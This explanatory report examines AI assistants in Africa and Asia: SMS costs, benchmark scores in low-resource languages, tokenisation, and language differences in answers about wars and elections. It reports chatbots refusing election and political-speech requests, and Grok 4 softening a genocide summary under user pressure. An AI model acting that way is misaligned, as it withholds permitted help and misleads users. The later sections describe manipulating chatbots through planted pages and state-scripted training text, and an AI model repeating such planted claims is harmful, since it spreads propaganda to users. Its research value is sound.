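In September 2025 the operator Africell launched AfriGPT in Angola. Customers send questions by text message or through USSD, a menu system they open by dialling a code such as *321#. *Africell Angola Launches AfriGPT, the Country’s First AI Service* (Wolfenden, 2025) gives the price as 30 kwanza a day, 90 a week or 300 a month, after one free day. The monthly plan costs about 33 US cents. Someone who can only afford to pay by the day would spend 900 kwanza over 30 days, three times the monthly price. The plans renew automatically while the customer has enough credit, so a person who tries the daily plan and forgets to cancel could pay that amount without asking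 any questions.

Few outside companies could match Africell's prices, because operators charge them a lot to send text messages. The Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* compares the lowest published prices in many countries. Sending 100 messages cost $5.33 for the median phone without internet, with prices ranging from $0.08 in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan. Users often have to pay to send their questions too.

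At the median price, message charges would make up about 98% of the cost of each reply with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 99.9% with GPT-5 nano, a much cheaper model. Cheaper AI would therefore barely reduce the cost of such a service.

The calculation assumes that each reply fits into one message. An average answer from the Sierra Leonean teachers' chatbot was 156 words long and would need six or seven messages. Sending it that way would cost 32 to 37 cents, slightly more than the data and computing for a thousand such answers over WhatsApp at 2024 prices.

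These charges seem far higher than the cost of delivering a message. Some governments cap what operators can charge each other to deliver texts, and the Center for Global Development found an average cap of $0.06 per 100 messages. If that covers an operator's costs, the median price is about 90 times higher than it needs to be. The comparison is rough, because the caps come from only some countries and large customers may negotiate discounts. Still, entrepreneurs told the Center that they had shelved plans because of message prices, including plans for services offering farming advice and help for pregnant women.

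Vanguard's *Kano gets AI maternal health push* (2026) reports on a service in northern Nigeria that aims to send health information to 25,000 mothers in Hausa and English and lets them ask questions. But a charity that runs such a service has to pay for it or get a special price from the mobile operator, while an operator can carry its own chatbot's messages at cost.

The Center for Global Development objects to this arrangement because the operator chooses one model for everyone, even if another is better at local languages. It wants regulators to challenge the prices so that other companies can compete. Without that competition, an Africell customer with a basic phone may have no other assistant to text if they doubt an answer from AfriGPT.

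## How well assistants work in languages with little written text online

An operator that chooses one assistant for all its customers also affects which languages they can use it in. By late 2026, the best models answered translated exam questions almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English, though the gap had been much larger a year earlier. Cheaper models still do noticeably worse outside English. Tests of other abilities, such as writing in a language, have been less encouraging. Most African languages have no scores.

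### A translated exam in 29 languages

Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MMLU-ProX*, a benchmark that covers 29 languages, from a hard English exam in 14 subjects with up to ten possible answers to each question. They cleaned up the English and had the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate the 11,829 questions into the 28 other languages. Claude reviewed and revised its own translations, and an OpenAI model checked them for serious mistakes.

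Professional translators rated a sample of 280 questions in 15 of the languages. The Yoruba law questions got poor ratings, so the team redid them. Translation accuracy averaged 4.70 out of 5 for Chinese and 4.06 for Yoruba, so translation errors may explain a little of the models' lower scores in Yoruba.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) averages the test scores of 15 models by region. On average, the models answered 64.6% of questions correctly in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages. Each model was given five solved examples and wrote out its reasoning for every question before choosing an answer.

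The African average of 41.3 overstates performance in languages with little text online. The published scores produce that average only if Arabic is one of the five languages, and Arabic has far more text online than the others. The other four average 36.5, with Swahili at about 50, Zulu at 38, Yoruba at 33 and Wolof at 25.

These averages also combine very different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5 in English, 75.0 in Swahili and 58.6 in Wolof. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.6 in both Wolof and Yoruba. Random guessing would score about 10, so most of its replies probably contained no usable answer. Even GPT-4o, a large model, scored lower in English (59.9) than in German (69.6), which can't be due to a shortage of English text. Small differences between languages on this exam may therefore have little to do with a model's ability in them.

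An earlier study, *Bridging the Gap* (2024), found that GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 points lower on average in 11 African languages than in English, depending on the test. Its scores varied even more among the African languages, with a gap of 23 to 56 points between the best, Afrikaans, and the worst, Bambara, which is spoken mainly in Mali.

### How far the gap has closed

The newest scores by language come from *Multilingual support*, a page published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It gives results for 14 languages besides English on MMLU, an older and easier exam. Each result is a percentage of the same model's English score, so 98.5% for Yoruba means the model got 985 questions right in Yoruba for every 1,000 it got right in English. The table compares these results with those in an October 2025 version of the page.

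| Claude model | Scores published | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, a leading model | October 2025 | 96.7% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Haiku 3.5, a cheap model | October 2025 | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Fable 5.2, a leading model | November 2026 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Haiku 5.5, a cheap model | November 2026 | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On this exam, the leading model now does almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The cheap model has improved even more, and now does better in Yoruba relative to English than the leading model did in 2025.

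The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Professionals translated the exam used for the 2025 scores. The 2026 scores come from Global-MMLU, which was translated by a mix of professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. The newer models also had the most time to reason before they answered. These differences could explain a few points, but hardly a rise from 46% to 87%.

A high average can also hide poor performance in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports an average score of 94.0% for Fable 5.1 across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa. If the model scored 95% in 41 of them, it could score 53% in the last and still average 94%.

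There appear to be no equally recent scores for Hausa, Amharic or Burmese. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), published for Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, includes an older comparison that covers Hausa, Amharic and 12 other African languages. Across seven kinds of task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same gap. Both models date from early 2025. Scores in Yoruba have improved since then, so current models have probably narrowed the gap in Hausa and Amharic too. Researchers released a set of tests for Burmese, *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), in February.

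### What cheaper models know

AI companies often give free users a smaller model or limit how many questions they can ask the best one. The charities and small firms that build chatbots pay for every answer, so they also have reason to choose a cheap model. A leading model's scores can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a free assistant.

The broadest recent comparison covers Swahili, or Kiswahili. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions drawn mostly from Kenyan school material. They work at Fab AI, which ran the Port Loko trial with Google. The questions cover what someone teaching children to read needs to know about the language, such as that the letters "dh" in *fedha* stand for one sound, not two. A native speaker who specialises in early literacy reviewed every question.

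The best models scored above 90%. Experts told the team that a trained Kenyan teacher would probably get 80 to 90%, though nobody tested any teachers. Smaller models did much worse, as the average scores show:

| Smallest device that could run the model | Number of models | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 106 | 91% | 79% |
| Powerful desktop computer | 4 | 61% | 41% |
| Phone or tablet | 11 | 47% | 24% |

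The bottom row covers models that could work without an internet connection, which would be useful where data is expensive. The best of them, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. It needs a tablet or an expensive phone, and a developer would have to compress it to fit, which would probably lower its score.

A data-free app is different because the model runs in the company's data centre. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model of the kind free users of the Gemini app have usually had, scored 96.3% in Swahili. The still cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 87.4%. So if Cassava's partners do give customers free data for Gemini, Swahili speakers may get a model that works well in their language.

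The cheapest cloud models were weaker. Among those that cost at most $0.10 per million tokens, the best scored 96.4% in English but 69.6% in Kiswahili, a gap that a developer who tested it only in English would miss.

How much a model reasons before it answers also affects its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini scored 80.0% in Kiswahili in its basic setting and 91.1% with a medium amount of reasoning. Reasoning costs money because the model writes extra text, so a company that wants to save on free users may allow less of it.

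All these scores probably overstate how well an assistant would work for someone using it in Kiswahili, because the questions were in English. Lelièvre and colleagues used English to separate what a model knows about Kiswahili from how well it understands instructions in it. They are also working on tests of whether models can write simple texts for beginning readers.

### Why a shortage of text matters

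A model must be trained on many sentences containing a word to learn what it means and how people use it. Most African languages do not have enough writing online for this. Azime and colleagues examined FineWeb-2, a collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English that developers use for training. It has 605 million documents in Russian but fewer than about 23 million, or less than 0.5% of the collection, in all African languages combined.

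Much of that text is in a few languages. Moroccan Arabic has the most documents, Afrikaans is second and Swahili is fourth. Counts of articles or documents can exaggerate the amount of material available for a model to learn from. Egyptian Arabic has the most Wikipedia articles of any African language, but software generated a large share of them from templates.

Models partly make up for the shortage of text by applying what they learned in one language to another. A model that learned about photosynthesis in English can use that knowledge to answer a question in Yoruba, provided it understands the question. This helps most with subjects people write about everywhere and least with those discussed only in Yoruba, because the model has no English account to draw on.

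The second problem is how software splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The software uses a fixed list of words and fragments chosen to cover common strings of letters in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Zulu word may need several. Amharic has its own script, and when the list has too few fragments in that script, the software falls back on the bytes that encode each letter, three per letter.

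*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured the result for several models. In the system that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, text takes this many times as many tokens as in English:

- French 1.2
- Hausa 1.4
- Swahili 1.5
- Yoruba 1.9
- Zulu 2.3
- Amharic 7.4

Because companies charge by the token, the same answer costs more in these languages. The Sierra Leonean teachers' chatbot cost about $0.30 per thousand answers at 2024 prices, including roughly $0.20 for its standing instructions. If the instructions had stayed in English but the conversations had been in Amharic, the other $0.10 would have become about $0.74. The total would have been about $0.94, which is about three times as much but still less than the $2.41 it costs to load a thousand web pages in Sierra Leone.

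Models also write one token at a time, so an Amharic reply takes longer. They can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A chatbot that keeps the last 8,000 tokens of a conversation keeps around 6,000 words of English, but only the Amharic equivalent of about 800 English words. Leading assistants have much larger limits, so the limit mostly affects cheap services that resend as little of the conversation as they can.

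Developers can close much of the gap in token counts between languages. In Google's Gemma 4, Amharic takes only 2.5 times as many tokens as English. Gemma 4 needs slightly more tokens than OpenAI's system for Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, which suggests that the number of tokens a language takes depends partly on which text fragments each company chooses as tokens.

Website owners can use machine translation to publish an English page in dozens of languages at almost no cost, including languages that the software handles badly. Machine-translated pages are a small share of the English text online, but they could be a large share of what a company collects for training in a language with little text. The model may then learn the software's mistakes as normal usage, and people may publish its output, which the next model learns from. Companies can filter out bad translations, but the filters also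 need good examples of the language.

Translated text isn't always harmful. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that a model adapted to African languages performed better when educational English documents were added to the African-language training text. The developers suggest that machine-translating such documents on a large scale could help close the remaining gap. This could work if the translations are good, so it is most promising for languages that already have decent translation software.

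Voice services also depend on speech recognition software, which needs transcribed recordings, and these are scarcer than text. If the software recognises each word correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it will get a whole ten-word question right about 60% of the time. At 80% per word, that falls to 11%. A model can often guess what the caller meant despite these mistakes, but it can't recover the name of a pest or a medicine that the software missed. A good exam score in Swahili therefore doesn't mean that someone with a basic phone can use an assistant in Swahili.

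### What translated exams miss

A model has to understand a multiple-choice question to answer it, but doesn't have to write a sentence in the language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models almost always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. A Qwen model's errors on mathematics problems translated into French, Russian and Thai all came from faulty reasoning rather than from misreading the problem. Part of the recent improvement on translated exams may therefore come from better reasoning rather than a better command of languages such as Yoruba.

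Skorobogat and colleagues propose a different test. One model translates an English passage into another language, or through a sequence of languages, and back into English. A second model compares the result with the original and scores it out of 100. Translations that score above 80 are generally good enough to use. Leading open models, which anyone can download, scored above 88 with widely written languages but below 50 with those that have little written text online. Problems included missing passages and made-up content.

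This test's results closely matched users' preferences, but that comparison covered only six versions of three models and seven major languages, including Chinese and Spanish, so the test may work less well for Wolof. Still, Azime and colleagues report a similar difference between understanding and writing. GPT-4.1 scored 84.8 at identifying a text's topic in African languages, close to its 89.7 in English, but had much more difficulty translating into African languages.

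Skorobogat and colleagues probably go too far when they argue that exams reveal little about how useful a model is to people who speak other languages. Someone who asks why a goat is coughing needs a model that knows about goats and writes clearly. The exams measure factual knowledge, though not fluent writing.

The benchmarks also cover a narrow set of subjects. The Lugha-Llama developers note that parts of MMLU are skewed towards knowledge of the United States and other Western countries. A model with a perfect score in Hausa might be able to answer questions about American law but not about land rights in Kano.

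Other tests instead use questions that people originally wrote in each language, often about their own region. On one of these, INCLUDE, Skorobogat and colleagues found that over 96% of the Qwen model's errors in Bengali and Chinese were wrong facts rather than misunderstood questions. MILU tests knowledge specific to India in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it, almost the same as on the translated exam, so the best models are not always weak on local knowledge. But Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil have large newspapers, film industries and websites, and results on a similar test in Bambara might be very different.

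Poor translation can also make a test unreliable. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined Icelandic tests and found clear differences between those native speakers had worked on and unchecked machine translations. It recommends that developers avoid machine-translated tests and use questions written by native speakers. Icelandic has only a few hundred thousand speakers, but they are rich, highly educated and well supplied with books. Poorer communities will find it harder to write and check their own tests.

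Health advice may be the most important gap in testing. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, a well-known test that uses 5,000 realistic conversations and more than 48,000 criteria that experts wrote. That isn't comparable with an exam score, because an answer can lose points for leaving something out, but it shows more room for error than the exams do. Anthropic did not publish the score by language, and there appears to be no widely used health test that native speakers wrote in a low-resource African language, although many callers to the Zambian phone line asked about health.

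Models seem to make up facts more often in languages with less text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found less invented content in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic. The smallest model invented the most. Another model checked the output, though, and it may have wrongly flagged more content in the smaller languages. Since the difference appears even between languages of rich countries, it would be surprising if models did better in Yoruba or Burmese. This study can't show how much worse they do in those languages.

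Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 facts about dates, relationships, quantities and places. When GPT-4o answered in English, it was most likely to be wrong about dates and relationships, which people need to know when they ask about a local election or a disputed death. Exam scores also don't capture problems with what assistants tell people about politics in different languages, or with how well their safeguards work.

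### Which language people choose

If an assistant works badly in someone's language, they can switch to another language, use the assistant less or stop using it. Daepp and Slaughter studied language switching in conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user, which gave them 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories.

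One study compared, for each country, the share of Copilot users who mostly wrote in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share of users was lower than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, and higher in Africa and Asia.

Daepp and Slaughter also compared the models' average MMLU-ProX score in each language with how often people used that language. Below a score of about 65, use was flat and less than a hundredth that of English, even for Arabic. Above 65, use tended to rise with the score. African languages were almost absent.

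This pattern may have causes other than people avoiding languages in which the chatbot performs badly. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poorer ones. Many African schools teach in English, so their students would type homework questions in English even if Copilot wrote perfect Hausa. Early users are also likely to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. Daepp and Slaughter included only people with at least five conversations, which left out anyone who tried Copilot in Hausa, got a bad answer and never came back.

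Misra and colleagues, cited by Daepp and Slaughter, estimate that in countries where low-resource languages predominate, the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower than the countries' demographics, economies and internet access would predict. This is a relative difference, so if those factors predict that 10% of people would use AI, about 8% do. The estimate suggests that language reduces AI use, but these countries may differ in other ways, such as how many companies advertise AI there.

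Both findings may be out of date. The Copilot conversations are from 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model, and models have since become much better in languages such as Yoruba. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment to see whether people then write more in their own languages. An operator that offers a free assistant could run a similar test by telling half its customers, chosen at random, that the assistant now works in Shona.

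In the meantime, people who know some English have good reason to use it, and the Sierra Leonean and Zambian services required it. People who speak only Bemba can't switch to English, and national averages can easily hide them because the users in the data are those the assistant already works for.

### Models for African languages

In October 2025 GSMA (2025) announced a joint effort to develop African language models with mobile operators including Airtel, MTN, Orange, Vodacom and Ethio Telecom, as well as Cassava, African researchers at Masakhane's African Languages Hub and others. A GSMA feasibility study had concluded that such models were technically possible and economically viable, but only if the organisations worked together. The partners planned working groups on data, computing power, skilled staff and policy, and promised to show their results at GSMA events. They do not appear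 to have released a model with published test scores yet.

In November 2024, Orange, a French operator with networks across West and Central Africa, announced plans to adapt Meta's Llama and OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, to Wolof and Pulaar, both widely spoken in Senegal. In 2025 it added OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, which companies can download and train further. The larger of these ranked 79th of the 121 models in the Kiswahili test, so extra training on African languages could plausibly improve it a good deal. Whisper may be even more useful, because the people with the fewest other sources of information often need to speak rather than type. Orange does not appear to have published accuracy figures for either language.

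Results from earlier adapted models show how difficult this is. In the comparison by Azime and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Lugha-Llama averaged 21.0 in African languages, the lowest of the models listed. It scored only 31.3 in English, so it probably had trouble following the test instructions as well as understanding the languages. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a general model of about the same size, scored 39.6 in African languages.

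General models have improved more than specialised ones, at least on published tests. This is encouraging for speakers of Swahili and Yoruba, because companies update their main models often and give them to everyone, but less so for speakers of smaller languages, because a company can't tell whether its model works in a language that has no tests. Azime and colleagues found enough material to rank only 58 African languages by how ready they are for AI safety tests, and put all the others in a single group that needs basic support first.

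African projects may contribute more through text, recordings and tests than through their own models. Masakhane's researchers can find people who know what a natural sentence in Luganda sounds like, and any developer could then use their work. Operators also have access to speech that AI companies lack, because their call centres take calls every day in languages that hardly appear online, with the accents, background noise and poor connections that a voice assistant would have to handle. If customers agreed to let operators record and transcribe some of these calls, even a few hundred hours could help with languages for which speech recognition barely works.

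## What assistants say about wars and elections in different languages

An assistant that writes fluent Arabic and Hebrew can still give different death tolls for the same air strike in the two languages. Translated exams can't reveal this because they contain only questions with an agreed answer. The best-known evidence comes from an old version of ChatGPT, and newer models also give different political answers in different languages. Audits in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka found many wrong answers about elections, but there appear to be no published tests of 2026 models on African elections in African languages.

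### One air strike, two death tolls

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. From a database of armed conflicts, they randomly chose 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds. For each strike, they gave the model the attacker, date and place and asked how many people died. One question was about the Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014.

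The model translated each question into the languages of both sides, either Hebrew and Arabic or Turkish and Kurdish. Because the number the model gives varies by chance, the researchers asked each question 50 times in each language, always in a new conversation, and collected about 10,000 answers. The model translated these back into English, the researchers coded them by hand, and native speakers checked a sample.

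The death tolls in the answers were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 11 or 12 points. These averages leave out answers that denied the strike or described a different event, which were much more common in the attacker's language. Counting them as zero deaths widens the gap to more than 50%. Many of the Turkish answers to questions about Kurdish deaths instead described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

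Arabic answers also mentioned dead children six times as often as Hebrew ones, while Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as Arabic ones.

GPT-3.5's death counts were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, and the Arabic ones were higher. When Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the strikes in Arabic news reports, the reported deaths matched the database. The model apparently couldn't connect a particular strike with its death toll, so it gave the toll of a more famous attack or a running total for a whole war. Deadly attacks get more coverage in the victims' language, which would explain why the errors were larger in that language.

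The researchers found a death toll in the Turkish press for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A model trained on almost no text about an event may well deny that it happened. The total amount of text in each language doesn't explain the results, because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew and Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, yet the gap ran in the same direction for both pairs.

A small repeat with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. Many assistants now search the web and could find the right report from a date and a place. The 34% figure describes GPT-3.5 and may be badly wrong for Gemini or ChatGPT today, since nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on a current assistant.

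### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

In the broadest recent test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, split evenly between those favouring Russia's arguments and those favouring Ukraine's. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings.

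Average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones gives a balance between -100 and 100. The balance was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine, but by very different amounts. It was -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian, -43 in Mandarin and -27 in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic.

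Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may explain the pattern, and cites a report by UN experts that Russian private military and security personnel had supported the Central African Republic's army. The Sango result may have a simpler explanation. A model that barely understands a statement may give it a middling score whichever side the statement favours, so the difference between the two sides' average scores would be close to zero. Mali, the Maldives and Laos were also among the countries with the least pro-Ukrainian results, and their main languages have little text online.

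Poor understanding of a language can't explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, because the models handle both well. It also doesn't easily explain Chupilkin's results for 41 mostly rich countries. Those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian ratings gave Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of -0.71 (-1 would be the strongest possible link). Across 183 countries, the link with United Nations votes on the war was weaker, at 0.38. The models probably do pick up some of the political slant of what people write in each language, but the Sango result is poor evidence of it.

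Searching the web may not remove this slant. Östling (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, gave models contradictory news text in five languages. All the models, including GPT-5.2, usually stated one version confidently and ignored the conflict. They also tended to favour information in the language of the question. If an assistant finds an army's statement in Burmese and a survivor's account in English, someone asking in Burmese may be told only the army's version.

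Users can also push an assistant towards denial. In an example from *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre so that it no longer opened by calling the killings genocide, although international courts have ruled that they were. Grok 4 changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the mention of genocide to a later section, where it presented it as one interpretation among several. This kind of pressure was the main trigger for failures in all the models tested.

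### Asking how to vote

Election questions are easier to grade, because an answer about a registration rule is either right or wrong. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, has worked with local partners to ask chatbots questions a voter might ask, such as when the election is, how to register, where to vote, and what to do if you can't get to the polling station.

The three audits below cover Africa and South Asia. The first is Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots*. The second is a joint study by Democracy Reporting International and AfricTivistes, the African activist network that published *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*. The third is Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* (2025).

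| Country and test date | Chatbots | Questions | Languages | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong or off topic | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, November 2024 | 4 | 11 | English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe, Ga | 24% | 11% | 46% | 19% |
| Senegal, April 2025 | 5 | 14 | French, Wolof | 21% | 18% | 32% | 29% |
| Sri Lanka, April 2025 | 4 | 16 | English, Sinhala, Tamil | 68% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

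AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025) dates the Senegal test to April 2025, but the slides with the results place it before the November 2024 vote. If the April date is correct, the chatbots did badly even though there had been five months to update them since the vote.

In Ghana, the chatbots' accuracy varied widely by language. ChatGPT answered 8 of the 11 questions correctly in English and 2 in Akan, while Claude answered 6 correctly in English and 9 each in Akan and Dagbani. No chatbot gave a correct answer in Ga, the main local language around the capital, Accra. The testers asked each question once, so some of this variation could be luck.

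The other differences between languages are small. In Senegal, 47% of answers in Wolof and 41% in French were at least partly wrong, a gap of about four answers out of 70. In Sri Lanka, 14 of the 64 Tamil answers were false or misleading, as were 14 of the English and 11 of the Sinhala answers. A difference of three answers is too small to support the "clear linguistic inequality" that Democracy Reporting International sees in the Sri Lankan results.

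One of the Tamil errors is more worrying than the averages because all four chatbots made it. When asked how to register, they told Tamil speakers they could do it at regional offices, which was not possible for this election. A voter who checked one assistant against another would have become more confident in the mistake.

All four also got the main candidates wrong, often by naming people from earlier elections. The Election Commission's website didn't have an up-to-date list at the time, so the chatbots pieced together answers from Wikipedia, news sites and official pages, a problem that better language skills would not have fixed.

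The auditors also asked four chatbots which party to vote for if you care about workers' rights, and which if you care about the rights of sexual minorities. The graders considered four of the eight English answers biased, compared with three of eight in Tamil and one of eight in Sinhala. Many of these were marked as biased for leaving out smaller parties.

### Newer tests, mostly elsewhere

The largest recent audits of election answers are American. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers 2,400 answers from six current models, in English and Spanish, across ten states, compared with 140 answers in Senegal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots.

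If an answer makes 11 separate claims and each is 96% likely to be right, the chance of at least one mistake is 36%. So the 36% figure above doesn't mean that 36% of what the chatbots wrote was false. A short answer to a voter's question could also be safer than a long one, because it makes fewer claims.

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks in February 2026 asking six chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's stories from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The French questions came from the BBC's service for Africa. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, even though the events were only hours old. In a one-day check without answer options, the chatbots scored about 16 points lower on average.

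Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote good Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often lacked details in the Hindi story. Over 70% of all errors came from finding the wrong source or none, rather than from misreading the right one.

Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and many news sites, so assistants could plausibly do much worse in a language with two or three small outlets. BBC stories are also unusually easy for search engines to find. The BBC publishes news in Hausa, Somali, Amharic and Burmese as well, so researchers could run the same test in those languages with few changes.

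### When an assistant won't answer

Gemini refused 73% of the questions in Ghana and 93% in Senegal, but none in Sri Lanka. If the dates are right, the Senegal and Sri Lanka tests took place in the same month. Google may have changed its policy or applied it differently across countries. Language can matter too. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that in 2024 Microsoft's Copilot applied its limits on election questions much more reliably in English than in German or Dutch.

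Democracy Reporting International and AfricTivistes consider refusing to answer the responsible choice, because users then know they have to look elsewhere. This is good advice for someone who can open the election commission's website. A customer whose free data covers only the assistant has to pay to follow the link, and a Sri Lankan who did so would not have found a current list of candidates. A more useful refusal would include the commission's phone number and suggest listening to the radio.

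The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board reports that the models refused, on average, 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, even though the request came from Australia. A model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the refusal came from training text, safety rules or deliberate restrictions.

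These results are about flyers, so they don't show that a model would refuse a factual question, such as how many protesters the police had shot. The Oversight Board also asked the models for opinions on governments and found no significant difference in refusal rates between the two groups of countries. But the opinions the models gave were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. That may be sensible advice for one frightened person, but it favours the government if millions of people get it from the same assistant.

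### Planted pages and data voids

Someone who wants to influence an assistant can publish pages for it to find. The best-studied attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

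*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later that found much less of this. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and repeated each one to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site warned that the claims were unverified or linked to disinformation, though about a third treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

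Several factors likely explain the difference from NewsGuard's result. According to the researchers, NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. It also did not publish all of its questions.

The assistants cited Pravda sites almost only on topics with few other sources. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and these produced almost no links to Pravda sites. The links came from narrow questions, including some about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that the main problem is data voids, and that people have exaggerated the danger of Russian manipulation.

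This is reassuring for an English speaker asking about a famous war, but much less so for someone asking in Wolof about a clash between two villages, because nearly every question of that kind falls into a data void. A propagandist would not need 150 sites to fill it. Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up, but in a language with few news sites, the first page on a subject might be enough. All 13 questions in the test were in English, so it provides little evidence about this risk.

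In ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, technology policy specialist Faith Mpara also points out that there is far less online about Ethiopia's Tigray conflict, Cameroon's Anglophone crisis or Nigeria's #EndSARS protests against police violence than about comparable events in the West.

A government's ordinary press releases can have the same effect on an AI model as text planted to influence it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for passages that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from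 known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of this material in the training data.

To test whether state-scripted articles change a model's answers, researchers gave a small open model extra training on them. After only 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. A ministry that published five articles a day would produce that many in three and a half years. However, this model had seen little Chinese before, and text added at the end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed in from the start.

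Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries where the state had more control over the media, commercial models described the government more favourably in the local language. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that state media caused the difference, but together with the training experiment it makes a strong case.

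### Whether answers change minds

Two large studies from December 2025 show that talking to an AI can shift political views. In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with a range of models. The models were most persuasive when their replies included many facts and figures. Suzgun and colleagues note that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

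The study in *Nature* took place around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposing voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with under 4 points in the United States.

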